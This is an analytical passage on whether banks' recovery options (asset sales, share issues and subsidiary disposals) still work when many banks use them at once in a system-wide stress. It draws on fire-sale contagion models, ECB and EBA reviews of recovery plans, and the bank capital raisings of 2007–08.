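In their March 2014 draft, Greenwood and colleagues applied the model to the 90 banks in the EBA's July 2011 stress test. They assumed that the government bonds of Greece, Ireland, Italy, Portugal and Spain lost half their value, and that every €1bn sold of any asset lowered its price by 0.01%, the milder assumption from the ten-bank example. The write-down on the bonds cost the banks €381bn, or 40.1% of their total equity. The fire sales that followed cost another 245% of equity, about six times as much.

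A loss of 245% would wipe out the banks' equity more than twice over, so the figure is hard to take literally. Much of it comes from assuming that banks can and do sell everything, including ordinary loans. When Greenwood and colleagues let banks sell only government bonds, the estimate fell to 23% (from a benchmark that the draft gives as 285% in this comparison). Letting banks also sell commercial property loans and mortgages raised it to 240%, and adding corporate loans raised it to 411%. If nobody can sell loans, their prices don't fall, and the banks that own them don't have to mark them down. Letting banks sell more of their assets can therefore make the whole system more fragile, even though it looks like an improvement in each bank's recovery plan.

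The ranking of banks by losses is probably more useful than the total. The banks that lost the most from the original shock were generally not those that lost the most from other banks' sales, and the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.17. A bank could own very few of the bonds that caused the crisis, conclude that its recovery plan would work, and still be among the worst affected.

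Some evidence suggests that investors had noticed banks' exposure to each other's sales. Among 49 listed banks, those that the model rated one standard deviation more exposed had share price falls about 5 percentage points larger between the end of 2009 and July 2011, after allowing for direct losses, size and leverage. This is weak support for the model because the sample is small and exposure to others' sales by itself explained only 9% of the differences in returns.

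### What if banks sell only when they have to?

Greenwood and colleagues assume that a bank sells assets after any loss, however small. Cont and Schaanning (2017), in *Fire sales, indirect contagion and systemic stress testing*, find this implausible over short periods, since a bank with plenty of spare capital has no reason to accept a bad price. In their model, a bank sells only when losses push its assets above the regulatory limit of 33 times its capital, and then sells enough to get back to about 31 times. This is closer to how a recovery plan works, because the bank carries on as normal until it is in serious trouble and then takes large actions all at once.

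They also assume that banks can't sell loans quickly, so banks can sell only bonds and other securities. They estimate a separate price effect for each of 148 types of security, mainly from trading volumes and volatility. They assume that banks have 20 days to sell and receive the average of the starting and final prices. If the resulting losses push more banks over the limit, another round of sales begins.

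Using EBA data on 90 European banks, Cont and Schaanning simulated losses on particular kinds of property loans, raising them gradually from 0% to 20%. Small losses had little effect. For Spanish property loans, fire sales became important once losses passed about 4–5%, and could then account for as much as 80% of the total damage. They estimate that losses of 4–10% on these loans would be about as severe as a reasonably tough official stress test, so the tipping point is within the range that supervisors already consider. Across their results, fire-sale losses equalled more than 35% of total losses and 20–40% of the banks' equity. But losses on commercial property in eastern Europe caused no fire sales, because they didn't push any bank over its limit.

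A tipping point makes recovery planning harder. If losses of 3% cause no forced sales but losses of 6% cause many, a bank can learn almost nothing from mild downturns about the price it would get for its assets in a severe one.

Cont and Schaanning's results also suggest that making each bank's own scenario harsher may not adequately allow for crowding. They found that a larger initial shock could reproduce the total loss from fire sales, but not how the loss was distributed between banks. Some banks were exposed to property markets in countries where they had made no loans, because they owned the same bonds as banks that had lent there. Many pairs of banks had no securities in common, but every pair was linked at least indirectly through other banks' holdings. A uniformly harsher scenario would be too severe for some banks and too mild for others, and a bank would need to know the others'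 holdings to tell which applied to it.

### How the danger changes over time

Duarte and Eisenbach (2021), in *Fire-Sale Spillovers and Systemic Risk*, extended the model of Greenwood and colleagues to follow American banks from 1999 to 2016, using regulatory data on the 100 largest bank holding companies in each quarter. They estimated how quickly each bank reduced its leverage, rather than assuming that it returned to its old leverage immediately. They applied the same hypothetical shock in every quarter, so any change in the result comes from changes in the banking system.

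Their index of vulnerability began to rise quickly in 2004 and had reached three times its 1999 level by the third quarter of 2008. About 60% of the increase came from banks reducing their leverage faster after losses and from illiquid assets becoming more concentrated in banks that were large, highly indebted and quick to sell. Growth in banks' size and debt also contributed. The index then fell sharply, and by 2015 it had settled at about 40% of its 1999 level.

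The fall after the crisis is reassuring because it suggests that more capital and less leverage make crowding less dangerous, even if banks' recovery plans are as similar as ever. Most of the information needed to detect the rise before the crisis was already in banks' regulatory filings, so a supervisor could in principle have seen years ahead that asset sales were becoming a less reliable option.

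Duarte and Eisenbach's February 2014 draft estimated that a 1% fall in the value of all assets in early 2013 would have led to fire-sale losses equal to 21% of the capital of American commercial banks. In their 2019 version, they normalised their measure to 100 at the start of the period, on the grounds that estimates of how sales affect prices differ by orders of magnitude.

Other researchers have applied versions of these models elsewhere. Pekárek (2022), in *Simulace „systémového“ rizika v důsledku náhlých výprodejů aktiv*, combined elements of the two approaches and found that fire sales would have added 69% to the banks' total losses in the EBA's 2018 stress test. Fire sales would then make up about two-fifths of the combined losses. This is similar to Cont and Schaanning's result, but the methods are too closely related for it to be independent confirmation. McKeown (2017), in *How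 vulnerable is the Canadian banking system to fire-sales?*, found that Canadian banks were resilient to all but the most extreme event because they had good assets, enough capital and enough liquid assets to meet their short-term debts, though they had become more vulnerable since 2011.

### How far can these estimates be trusted?

The biggest weakness of the ten-bank example is its assumption about how far sales lower prices. Cont and Schaanning estimate that selling €10bn over 20 days would lower the price of US government bonds by 0.002%, German ones by 0.05% and Portuguese ones by 0.58%. Greenwood and colleagues use 0.1% for all assets, and accept that this may be too low for loans. The ten-bank example assumes the equivalent of 0.5% for €10bn, which is close to the estimate for Portuguese government bonds. That could easily be too low for a portfolio of small-business loans, which take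 much longer to value and have far fewer buyers. Duarte and Eisenbach knew of no empirical estimates for bank loans or for fire sales by banks, so nobody can say with much confidence whether the benefit of such a sale would disappear with three sellers or with fifteen.

Pension funds, insurers and funds that specialise in distressed debt may step in once prices are low enough, which is a good reason to expect smaller losses. Cont and Schaanning allow for this by assuming that no price falls by more than half. In their model, selling more slowly also reduces losses, and giving banks four times as long to sell halves the effect on the price. If the same rule held over the 18 months that the EBA allows for capital options, the effect would be less than a quarter of what it is over 20 days. But the rule was designed for traded bonds, and applying it to 18 months is a large extrapolation. A bank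 that is losing its depositors' confidence also won't have 18 months.

Greenwood and colleagues, by contrast, found that total losses were much the same when banks sold gradually, because in their model the price doesn't recover between sales. The disagreement depends on whether new buyers arrive while the banks wait. They probably would after a short panic, but this is much less clear in a long recession.

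Banks also can't count on everyone outside the banking system to buy. Investment funds have to sell when their investors ask for their money back, and some insurers face capital rules of their own. According to a summary in Finadium, a trade publication, researchers at the Bank of England and University College London modelled fire sales by British banks and non-banks together. They found that stress simulations can severely underestimate losses if they ignore the assets that different sectors hold in common.

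Accounting rules limit how far the damage spreads. Banks carry most of their loans at cost, less repayments and an allowance for expected defaults, so a fall in the market price doesn't affect CET1 unless the bank sells. If the ten example banks held all their loans at cost, a bank that kept them would stay at 6% whatever the others did. The sixth seller would gain nothing, and a seventh would be better off not selling. Crowding would then make the option worthless to some of the banks, but it wouldn't weaken all of them.

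However, accounting at cost makes it harder to see that a loan sale has lost its value as a recovery option. A bank can keep listing a €10bn loan sale in its recovery plan at close to book value long after the price buyers would pay has fallen by 5%. A bank with enough cash can avoid that loss by keeping the loans until borrowers repay them, but one that has to meet withdrawals can't wait, and selling the loans may leave it short of capital.

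## Can many banks raise capital or sell businesses at the same time?

A bank that would lose too much by selling loans can issue shares or sell a whole business instead. Both options depend on outside investors or buyers who are able and willing to put money into a bank. In a system-wide stress, many banks will be looking for the same investors and buyers.

### Why a weak bank's shares are hard to sell

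Investors often treat a share issue as bad news. The economists Stewart Myers and Nicholas Majluf gave the standard explanation in 1984. Managers know more about their company than investors do, and they are keener to sell shares when they think the price is too high.

Suppose investors think the example bank is equally likely to be worth €3bn or €1bn, so they value it at €2bn. The bank sells €1bn of shares to new investors, who get a third of it. If the bank was worth €3bn before the sale, it is now worth €4bn, and the old shareholders' two-thirds is worth €2.67bn, a loss of €0.33bn. If it was worth €1bn, their two-thirds is now worth €1.33bn, a gain of €0.33bn. Managers who know that their bank is strong therefore have a reason not to issue shares. Investors can work this out, so they assume that a bank that does issue is worth only €1bn, a problem economists call adverse selection.

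Adverse selection shouldn't matter if the existing shareholders buy all the new shares, because they can't overcharge or undercharge themselves. But *The Leverage Ratchet Effect* (Admati, DeMarzo and colleagues, 2018) points out that heavily indebted firms resist every way of reducing their debt, including offering new shares to existing shareholders. The paper attributes this to debt overhang, in which new money makes the existing debt safer, so part of the benefit goes to creditors.

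For example, suppose the bank has €20bn of bonds that trade at 95 cents per euro. It raises €1bn of capital, default becomes less likely, and the bonds rise to 96.5 cents. The bondholders gain €0.3bn. If the new money creates no extra value, that gain comes from the shareholders, who have put in €1bn and seen the value of their shares rise by only €0.7bn. Admati and colleagues show that shareholders would resist even if less debt made the firm as a whole much more valuable, since creditors would get the benefit. (They assume that the creditors are too dispersed to negotiate a deal in which they share it.)

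Shareholders forced to reduce debt will often prefer to sell assets and buy back the debt that ranks lowest for repayment. The remaining creditors bear part of the cost because they are left with claims on fewer and possibly riskier assets. Shareholders may prefer this even at fire-sale prices. Debt overhang can therefore push banks away from issuing shares and towards asset sales that lower prices for everyone else.

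### A rights issue for the example bank

In a rights issue, a company offers new shares to its existing shareholders in proportion to what they own, usually well below the market price. Shareholders who don't want to buy can normally sell their rights. Companies offer the discount because the market price may fall while the offer is open, and nobody will buy if it falls below the offer price.

Bankers usually measure the discount against the theoretical ex-rights price. This is the price at which the shares should trade after the issue if the company's market value rises by exactly the amount raised:

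Theoretical ex-rights price = (market value before the issue + money raised) ÷ number of shares after the issue

The example bank needs €1bn to raise its CET1 ratio from 6% to 8%. It has 1bn shares and offers new ones at 40% below the theoretical ex-rights price. If its shares trade at €5, it has to issue about 0.38bn new ones at €2.60 each. If they trade at €2, it has to issue 1.25bn at €0.80, which more than doubles the number of shares.

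With these numbers, the calculation simplifies to:

Issue price = 0.6 × current share price − €0.40

The issue price reaches zero when the current price is about €0.67, and the bank then can't raise €1bn at a 40% discount, however many shares it offers. Investors who pay €1bn at this discount must receive shares worth €1.67bn. The extra €0.67bn comes out of the value of the old shares, so those shares must be worth more than that before the issue.

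This isn't an absolute limit, because the discount costs nothing to a shareholder who uses the rights. Someone with 100 shares at €2 would pay €100 for 125 more and end up with 225 shares worth €300 in total. A bank with a very low share price could try a smaller discount, but then a smaller fall in the market would be enough to make the offer fail.

Debt overhang makes it harder to raise capital by issuing shares. If bondholders capture €0.3bn of the new money, as in the earlier example, the bank's market value rises by only €0.7bn. At a share price of €2, the bank has to sell 1.61bn new shares at €0.62 each. The issue becomes impossible when the share price falls to about €0.97, instead of €0.67.

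### What if twenty banks issue together?

Suppose there are twenty copies of the example bank, each with a market value of €2bn, and an investor owns the same percentage of each. If one bank issues €1bn of shares, the investor needs new cash equal to 2.5% of the total value of those holdings to take up the rights in full. If all twenty issue, the figure is 50%. Investors who don't have the cash will try to sell their rights, but with so many for sale, they may get much less than the rights should be worth.

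Underwriters could also run short of money. These are investment banks that promise, for a fee, to buy any shares that investors don't. An underwriter that would guarantee one €1bn issue might refuse to guarantee several, because a fall in the market could leave it holding most of the shares from every issue. Many underwriters also belong to large banking groups, which may need new capital themselves.

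Bertsch and Mariathasan (2021), in *Optimal bank leverage and recapitalization in crowded markets*, model the shortage of investors. Anyone in their model can invest in risky bank assets or shares, but this is harder for some people than others, for instance because they know less about finance. When only a few banks need capital, the people who find investing easiest provide it. As more banks need it, they have to attract less willing investors, who demand a higher return. Some risky banks then can't raise enough even if they give the new investors the entire bank. This limit depends on how much capital all banks need in total, so a bank that could have recovered if it alone needed capital may fail when many others need it too.

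The table shows how many shares the example bank would have to issue, and at what price, if investors demanded a larger discount.

| Share price before the issue | 40% discount | 50% discount | 60% discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| €5 | 0.38bn at €2.60 | 0.50bn at €2.00 | 0.71bn at €1.40 |
| €2 | 1.25bn at €0.80 | 2.00bn at €0.50 | 5.00bn at €0.20 |
| €1 | 5.00bn at €0.20 | Impossible | Impossible |

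In a system-wide stress, the shock would lower the bank's share price, and the discount on new shares would probably increase because many banks would be selling them at once. A bank that planned to sell 0.38bn shares could have to sell 5bn, or could be unable to raise the money at all.

Bertsch and Mariathasan cite an estimate by Schularick and colleagues, made early in the Covid-19 pandemic, that euro-area banks could be short of between €142bn and €600bn of capital, depending on the scenario. They also cite research linking the large share issues after the 2009 US stress tests to a rising cost of capital for the banks that had failed the tests. This fits their model, but investors also had most reason to worry about those banks, which could explain the rise as well.

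Some banks might not even try to raise capital. *Capital Forbearance in the Bank Recovery and Resolution Game* (Martynova, Perotti and Suarez, 2022) models a supervisor that asks weak banks to raise capital and can force a more painful recapitalisation on those that don't. Debt overhang makes shareholders reluctant, so they comply only if they take the threat of forced recapitalisation seriously. If the political and financial cost of intervening rises steeply with the number of banks, the threat weakens as more banks refuse, which gives each bank more reason to refuse. If the cost rises more gently, the supervisor presses harder as more banks refuse, so each has less reason to refuse.

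### Could issuing together make it easier?

Issuing shares at the same time as other banks might well be easier for a bank that investors would distrust if it issued alone. If a supervisor orders strong and weak banks alike to issue, investors learn nothing about a bank from its decision to do so. In the adverse selection example, the share price would then stay at €2 instead of falling to €1, and at a 40% discount the bank would have to issue 1.25bn shares instead of 5bn. Crowding would have to increase the discount to 60% to cancel out this benefit, as the table shows.

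Admati and colleagues agree that adverse selection becomes irrelevant when a regulator imposes the change and managers have no discretion. But an order from a supervisor doesn't remove debt overhang or give investors more money. Bertsch and Mariathasan also cite a 1994 study by Cornett and Tehranian, which found that bank share prices tend to fall even after involuntary issues, so adverse selection can't fully explain the falls. The benefit also depends on strong banks taking part, because if the supervisor orders only the weakest banks to issue, investors will learn from the order which banks those are.

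### Who can buy a bank's businesses?

The obvious buyer for a bank's subsidiary is another bank, which already has the licences, staff and computer systems to run it. A study of American bank failures between 1985 and 1988 found that selling a failed bank to another bank preserved significant value that liquidation would have destroyed (cited in Acharya and Yorulmazer, 2007, *Too many to fail*).

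But a bank needs spare capital to buy a business. In section 1, the example bank raised its CET1 ratio from 6% to 8% by selling a subsidiary with €10bn of risk-weighted assets for €0.2bn more than book value. Suppose the buyer is a healthy rival with €5bn of CET1 and €50bn of risk-weighted assets, and it pays cash. The purchase adds €10bn to its risk-weighted assets, and regulators deduct the €0.2bn premium from its CET1. The buyer now has €4.8bn against €60bn, so its ratio falls from 10% to 8%.

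The sale leaves the two banks with the same total capital as before. It can still help after a fraud at one bank, because it moves the subsidiary to a bank that can support it. In a system-wide stress, it helps only if some banks still have capital to spare. A rival that was also at 6% would fall to about 4.7% if it bought the subsidiary on the same terms.

A bank buying a business from another bank could save cash by paying with its own shares, but then the seller would get no cash. Regulators also limit how far a bank can rely on capital invested in other banks, so the seller might have to sell the shares, probably while other banks are trying to issue new ones.

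Approval also takes time. EU supervisors have up to 60 working days to assess the buyer of a bank once its application is complete, and can pause the assessment to ask for more information. The competition authorities may have to approve the deal too. Before any of this, the seller has to find a buyer and let it examine the books. This could all fit into the 18 months the EBA allows for capital options, but it would be difficult to complete in time for a bank that needs the cash within six months.

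The seller also gives up the subsidiary's earnings. If the subsidiary earns €0.3bn a year, a bank that kept it and retained those profits would reach 8% in about three years and four months, even if the rest of the bank earned nothing. A bank that may not survive the year should probably still sell, but the sale may make investors less interested if it later issues shares.

### Rivals become sellers too

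As with loans, the shock that forces one bank to sell a business has often also hurt its rivals, who are the most likely buyers. They may then have businesses to sell too.

Acharya and Yorulmazer show why this matters with a model of two banks that can lend to the same industry or to different ones. Suppose each bank has a 10% chance of failing. If they lend to different industries and fail independently, there is a 90% chance that when one fails, the other has survived and can buy it. If they lend to the same industry, they always fail together, so the only possible buyers are outsiders, who pay less because they are less good at running a bank. The regulator then has to choose between selling to outsiders and a bailout, and it bails out both banks if outsiders would waste enough of the banks' value.

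Banks can anticipate this. In the model, a surviving bank buys its failed rival at a discount, which gives each bank a reason to make different loans from the other. But if the banks expect a bailout when they fail together, and the subsidy would be worth more to them than the discount, they do better by making the same loans. This is the "too many to fail" problem. The regulator would like to promise not to rescue anyone, but once both banks have failed, a rescue is the cheaper choice. A bank's owners can still expect a bailout even though EU law doesn't let the bank rely on one in its recovery plan.

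*Cash-in-the-Market Pricing and Optimal Resolution of Bank Failures* (Acharya and Yorulmazer, 2006) models a system of many banks in which each failure puts another bank up for sale and removes a potential buyer. The table below illustrates this with invented numbers for ten banks. A failed bank is worth €3bn to another bank and €2bn to outsiders. Each surviving bank has €1bn to spend, and outsiders have €4bn between them.

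| Failed banks | Survivors' money | Price of each failed bank | Who buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | €8bn | €3.0bn | Survivors |
| 3 | €7bn | €2.3bn | Survivors |
| 4 | €6bn | €2.0bn | Survivors and outsiders |
| 5 | €5bn | €1.8bn | Survivors and outsiders |
| 7 | €3bn | €1.0bn | Survivors and outsiders |

When two banks fail, the survivors have more than enough money and bid the price up to full value. By the seventh failure, the price has fallen by two-thirds.

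These models are about banks that have already failed, whereas a bank in recovery can sell a subsidiary earlier and choose which one to sell. They also leave out some reasons for banks to differ, such as avoiding competition for the same borrowers. Smaller banks should be the most eager to copy others, because they can't afford to buy a large rival that fails. There is some evidence of the copying that the two-bank model predicts. Acharya and Yorulmazer cite research that found American regional banks following 24 large banks into lending to developing countries before the debt crisis of 1982–84. But the regional banks may have followed simply because they assumed the large banks knew what they were doing.

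A failing bank's size also limits who can buy it. White and Yorulmazer (2014), in *Bank Resolution Concepts, Trade-offs, and Changes in Practices*, point out that a small bank, even a healthy one, may have neither the money to buy a large bank nor the expertise to run it. They also expect buyers to bid less for complex assets, because such assets are harder to value.

A buyer that looks strong can turn out to be weak. In October 2007, Royal Bank of Scotland, Fortis and the Spanish bank Santander jointly bought the Dutch bank ABN Amro. Royal Bank of Scotland and Fortis then got into trouble, and the British and Dutch governments nationalised their parts of it. Santander was still able to buy the British bank Alliance & Leicester for £1.26bn in July 2008. A foreign bank can be a useful buyer if the crisis hasn't reached its own country yet, but a bank can't be sure of that when it writes its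 recovery plan.

### Buyers from outside banking

Insurers, private equity firms and sovereign wealth funds may have money to buy businesses when banks don't. The assumption that outsiders run banking businesses badly is less convincing when they buy a whole subsidiary than when they buy a portfolio of loans, because they also get the managers and staff who know the borrowers. An insurer might even be a better owner of an asset management or insurance business than a bank. Sales to outsiders also help the banking system, because banks no longer have to provide the capital that supports the business.

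However, private equity firms often rely on borrowed money, which is hard to get in a panic, and supervisors may be wary of a buyer that has never owned a bank. Outside investors may also provide too little capital. Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC invested in the Swiss bank UBS in December 2007, but by October 2008 UBS still needed CHF 6bn from the Swiss government and a central bank loan to move troubled assets off its balance sheet.

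Share issues and disposals can also compete for the same outside money. In an extension of their many-bank model, Acharya and Yorulmazer let the surviving banks issue shares to buy failed banks. This supports the price of failed banks at first. But once failed banks are cheap enough for outside investors to profit from buying them directly, those investors will buy the survivors' shares only at a discount too. A supervisor that checks separately whether the market could absorb all the planned share issues and all the planned disposals may therefore count the same investors twice.

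## How much recovery capacity did supervisors find would be lost in a common shock?

The ECB has used banks' own recovery plans to estimate how much capacity they would lose if their main options stopped working. According to its *COVID-19 exposes weaknesses in banks' recovery plans* (2021), banks that could neither raise capital nor sell subsidiaries would lose 60% of their CET1 recovery capacity on average.

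### What the ECB took out of the plans

Banks submitted these plans in 2019, before the pandemic, so the 60% reflects what they expected to be able to do rather than what they managed in 2020. The ECB analysed 93 plans, assumed that capital issues and subsidiary sales would bring in nothing, and added up the rest. The ECB's *Benchmarking of Recovery Plans*, a more detailed set of slides, puts the loss at 60.5% of the capacity in each bank's best scenario.

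Suppose the example bank, whose CET1 ratio has fallen from 10% to 6%, has options that would add 5 percentage points in its best scenario. A share issue and the sale of a subsidiary account for 3 of those points. The bank could raise its ratio to 11% with every option available, but only to 8% without those two.

For liquidity, most banks' biggest option is wholesale funding, which means borrowing from other banks and professional investors instead of from depositors. Without it, the ECB found that liquidity recovery capacity would fall by 27%. The slides show that this figure needs some care:

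- The ECB also removed the cash that banks expected from capital issues and disposals, so the 27% isn't due to wholesale funding alone.
- It left in borrowing from ordinary central bank facilities. This is reasonable, since central banks usually keep lending in a panic, but it probably helps explain why liquidity held up better than capital.
- The 27% applies to each bank's best scenario, and the slides give a range of 27% to 36%.

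The ECB also estimated that a bank would need six months to mobilise half of its liquidity recovery capacity in a pandemic, compared with three months under its original assumptions. For a bank that is losing deposits, this delay could easily matter more than the reduction in total capacity.

Some banks might also start using their recovery options too late. By 31 August 2020, only 28% of the large banks had reported to the ECB that they had breached a macroeconomic indicator in their recovery plans, such as a fall in GDP. Yet forecasts in July suggested that the euro-area economy had shrunk by more than 12% in the second quarter. These indicators could also make crowding worse, because every bank in a country sees the same GDP figure on the same day, and banks with similar thresholds may all start looking for buyers at once.

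### Why two failed options can cost so much

At 37.5% of the banks, two options provided 80% of overall recovery capacity. The ECB slides also show that at 16% of banks a single option provided at least 80% of capital capacity, and three banks had only one option. Issuing capital accounted for more than half of capital capacity at 26 banks, and for all of it at two.

These banks may still have listed many options. The average number rose from 22 in the 2018 plans to 27 in the 2019 plans, but an extra option does little for a bank if it raises hardly any money. *ECB report on recovery plans* (Bock, 2019) breaks down the options in 95 banks' 2017 plans. The average plan had 21.4 options, including 4.1 disposals, 3.4 asset sales and 2.6 ways of raising capital, so nearly half depended on finding an outside buyer or investor. Only about two were cost savings or retained earnings, which need neither.

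A simple formula shows why this dependence matters. Suppose two options each fail with probability p, and the correlation between their failures is ρ. The correlation is 0 if the failures are independent and 1 if the options always fail together.

Chance that both fail = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

If each option fails 20% of the time and the failures are independent, both fail 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. With a correlation of 0.5, the second term adds 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 8%, so both fail 12% of the time. (If the two options have different failure probabilities, p and q, the chance is pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)).)

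| Correlation | Both work | Only one works | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 32% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 72% | 16% | 12% |
| 1 | 80% | 0% | 20% |

In every row, an average of 1.6 of the two options work, so a bank's estimate of its average recovery capacity will be the same whatever the correlation. But the chance that both options fail is three times as high at a correlation of 0.5 as at 0.

A market panic can easily produce a correlation of 0.5 between the failures of two recovery options. Suppose markets are in a panic on one in three of the occasions when a bank needs its recovery plan. Both options always work in calm markets, but in a panic each fails 60% of the time, independently of the other. Over all occasions, each option fails 20% of the time and both fail 12% of the time, which gives a correlation of 0.5. During a panic, however, both fail 36% of the time. For a bank that wants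 to know how its plan would perform in a system-wide stress, the relevant figure is 36%, nine times the 4% it would get by assuming that the options' 20% failure rates are independent.

More options would help, though less than a bank might expect. If five options each failed 20% of the time independently, all five would fail together about 0.03% of the time. In the panic example, all five fail together 2.6% of the time overall and nearly 8% of the time in a panic. These probabilities are invented, and severe crises are too rare to estimate the real ones well.

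### Why was the ECB's later figure only 15%?

Six months after publishing the 60% figure, the ECB published another that looked much better. *Challenging banks' capacity to recover from severe crises* (2021) reports that ECB supervisors put banks' capital recovery capacity in a very severe stress 15% below the banks' own estimates.

The 60% figure measures how much recovery capacity banks would lose if capital issues and subsidiary sales brought in nothing, while the 15% measures how far banks overestimated what their options would bring in. Supervisors arrived at the 15% by checking the gains that banks had claimed and challenging the assumptions behind them, without assuming that any type of option would fail completely. The starting points probably differ too, because a bank estimating its capacity in a severe stress should already have allowed for some of the damage.

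Both figures could be right for the same bank, as this invented example shows.

| Estimate of the example bank's capacity | Share issue and subsidiary sale | Other options | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's best scenario | 3.0 points | 2.0 points | 5.0 points |
| Same scenario, with no share issue or subsidiary sale | 0 | 2.0 points | 2.0 points (60% lower) |
| Bank's estimate for a severe stress | 2.2 points | 1.8 points | 4.0 points |
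| Supervisor's estimate for the same severe stress | 1.6 points | 1.8 points | 3.4 points (15% lower) |

The supervisor's estimate of 3.4 points is 32% below the bank's best scenario. The 15% is smaller because it measures only how optimistic the bank was after making its own allowance for the stress, so even for this bank it covers only part of the capacity lost in a severe stress. The 60% is the better guide to a shock that closes the market for bank shares and subsidiaries altogether. The loss would probably be smaller in a deep recession in which some investors are still buying.

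Supervisors had the most doubts about options that depend on other people. They disagreed that almost 30% of the options banks had called highly feasible in a stress were highly feasible. They also thought banks had allowed too little time for 25% of capital increases and disposals. Banks' timelines were most realistic for cost savings, commercial measures and risk reductions, which are mainly under their own control. The ECB found liquidity options largely effective.

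Asset managers, custodians (which hold securities for investors), investment banks and promotional lenders (which lend to support public policy goals) had somewhat more capital recovery capacity than other types of bank, such as universal banks. The ECB didn't accept a bank's business model as an excuse for low capacity, and said that banks could still improve by preparing their options better or adding new ones.

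### How realistic were the banks' own figures?

The 60% is a share of what banks claimed they could do, and some of those claims were hard to believe. According to the ECB's *Report on recovery plans* (2018), the average bank claimed in its 2017 plan that it could raise its CET1 ratio by 13 percentage points within a year. The average CET1 ratio was close to that at the time, so banks were claiming they could roughly double it. They also expected to raise their liquidity coverage ratios by 220 points. The ECB suspected both figures were too high. It found that some banks planned to securitise loans they would already have sold, and that some often assumed they could use every option without restriction at any time.

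If the 2019 plans were similarly optimistic, part of the 60% is capacity that never existed, and the remaining options may be overvalued too. A bank that claims 13 points of recovery capacity and loses 60% of it still has 5.2 points on paper, which would be plenty for the example bank, but the real figure may be lower.

The EBA's earlier *Comparative report on recovery options* (2017) helps explain where such estimates came from. It compared the plans of 23 cross-border banking groups from 12 EU countries. Almost half of the plans gave very little detail to support their calculations. Some banks applied the same discount to the sale of quite different subsidiaries, and some plans used the same assumptions for every scenario. Some gave valuations only for business as usual, which leave out common-cause losses and crowding.

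Other banks were more careful. Roughly a third of the plans explained in detail how the bank had calculated the discount on new shares, often using experience from the financial crisis. About half gave information on possible buyers for the bank's businesses, including how a severe crisis might affect those buyers.

Banks proposed weaker remedies for a shortage of buyers. These included listing potential buyers, hiring advisers and keeping in touch with investors, which could save time when one bank is in trouble. In a common shock, however, several banks may have the same names on their lists. Some banks also suggested financing part of the purchase themselves, which would make a sale easier but bring in less cash.

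### Does the 60% include crowding?

The ECB assumed that the markets for capital and subsidiaries had closed, so its calculation would give the same result for a bank whether that bank alone or all 93 were carrying out their recovery plans. Its 60% is therefore an estimate of the recovery capacity lost to a common cause, and crowding could make the total loss larger or smaller.

The loss of recovery capacity could be smaller than estimated, because a complete market closure is an extreme assumption. Some banks may still sell shares or subsidiaries at a low price in a crowded market, so a supervisor that assumes these sales would raise nothing would overstate the loss.

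The loss could be larger because the ECB left the other options at the values in the banks' plans, and some of these need buyers too. Suppose 0.7 of the example bank's remaining 2 points come from selling loans. If enough other banks sell similar loans, prices can fall far enough to eliminate this benefit, as in the ten-bank example in section 3. The bank would then have 1.3 of its original 5 points, a loss of 74%.

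The ECB's 2018 data on disposals show how many businesses banks said they could sell at the same time, which gives some idea of how crowded the market could become.

| Simultaneous disposals | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of banks | 32 | 14 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 28 |

The ECB criticised the 28 banks at the top end because they often ignored the effect on prices, and because selling so much at once could alarm the market about the bank. The totals across banks are more worrying, because if all 93 banks carried out the disposals they thought possible, they would put at least 273 businesses up for sale, and many of the natural buyers would be selling too.

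That total is in one sense an upper bound on what these banks would try to sell, since no bank would need every option in every crisis. Many of the businesses may also be small, and some of the 32 banks with no disposals planned might be willing to buy.

The timing of share issues could add to the crowding. Around 80% of the groups in the EBA review expected to complete a public share offering within four months. If a common shock made most of them start at about the same time, they would be asking investors for money in the same few months. Disposals would be more spread out, with estimates ranging from one month to three years. Still, about 70% of the groups expected to finish them within a year.

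### What has changed since 2021?

These estimates are now at least five years old, and both banks and the rules have changed. The ECB (2025) put the average CET1 ratio of the large banks it supervises at 16.1% in the second quarter of 2025. An average bank with that much capital would have to suffer very large losses before it needed its recovery plan, but if it did need the plan, the capital wouldn't help it find more buyers.

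The ECB's 60% calculation covered 12 months of benefits from capital options, but banks may now count 18. Banks can complete more disposals in 18 months, so repeating the calculation might show them losing an even larger share of their capacity. But the EBA introduced its 2023 guidelines partly because banks had been calculating capacity in very different ways, and stricter estimates could reduce the amount that banks initially claim.

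More recently, the EBA has examined dry runs, exercises that test whether banks could put their recovery plans into action. According to Cyprus Mail's *Banks urged to embed dry runs within broader risk management* (2026), the EBA found wide differences in how banks conduct them. It concluded that useful dry runs help banks respond in time, and that most banks use the lessons to improve their plans. A summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, *EBA report on recovery plans dry runs*, adds that the banks came from ten EU countries and that the rules don't explicitly cover such exercises. Even if a dry run reveals that a bank needs eight months to prepare a subsidiary for sale instead of the four in its plan, it can't show how many other banks would be trying to sell one by then.

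## What happened to these options in past crises?

The ECB calculated its 60% figure from banks' own plans. The evidence from real crises is less gloomy than one might expect from the models. In 2009, ten large American banks had to raise capital at the same time, and nine did.

The evidence is limited. Only about five episodes since 2007 have put many banks under pressure at once. Governments or central banks intervened in all of them, so these episodes don't show what the private options would have achieved on their own. The first formal recovery plans date from 2011, so banks in 2008 and 2009 used the same options without such plans.

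### From private to public capital, 2007–08

At the start of the crisis, banks could still find investors. In late 2007, Citigroup raised $7.5bn from Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund and Morgan Stanley raised $5bn from China's.

Four British banks asked their shareholders for about £21bn in the spring and summer of 2008. Royal Bank of Scotland sought £12bn, Barclays £4.5bn, HBOS £4bn and the mortgage lender Bradford & Bingley £0.4bn. Shareholders took up around 95% of the shares that Royal Bank of Scotland offered, but only 28% at Bradford & Bingley, 19% at Barclays and 8% at HBOS. All four banks still raised the money because underwriters or investors lined up in advance bought the rest.

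Crowding and falling share prices could both explain this. Many of the same people owned shares in several of these banks, and Royal Bank of Scotland asked them for money first. But bank shares were also falling throughout those months, and HBOS's share price dropped below its offer price, so no shareholder had a reason to buy from HBOS instead of in the market. If the price fell because investors feared losses on mortgages, the offer would have failed even if no other bank had been issuing shares. The take-up figures don't show how much each cause contributed.

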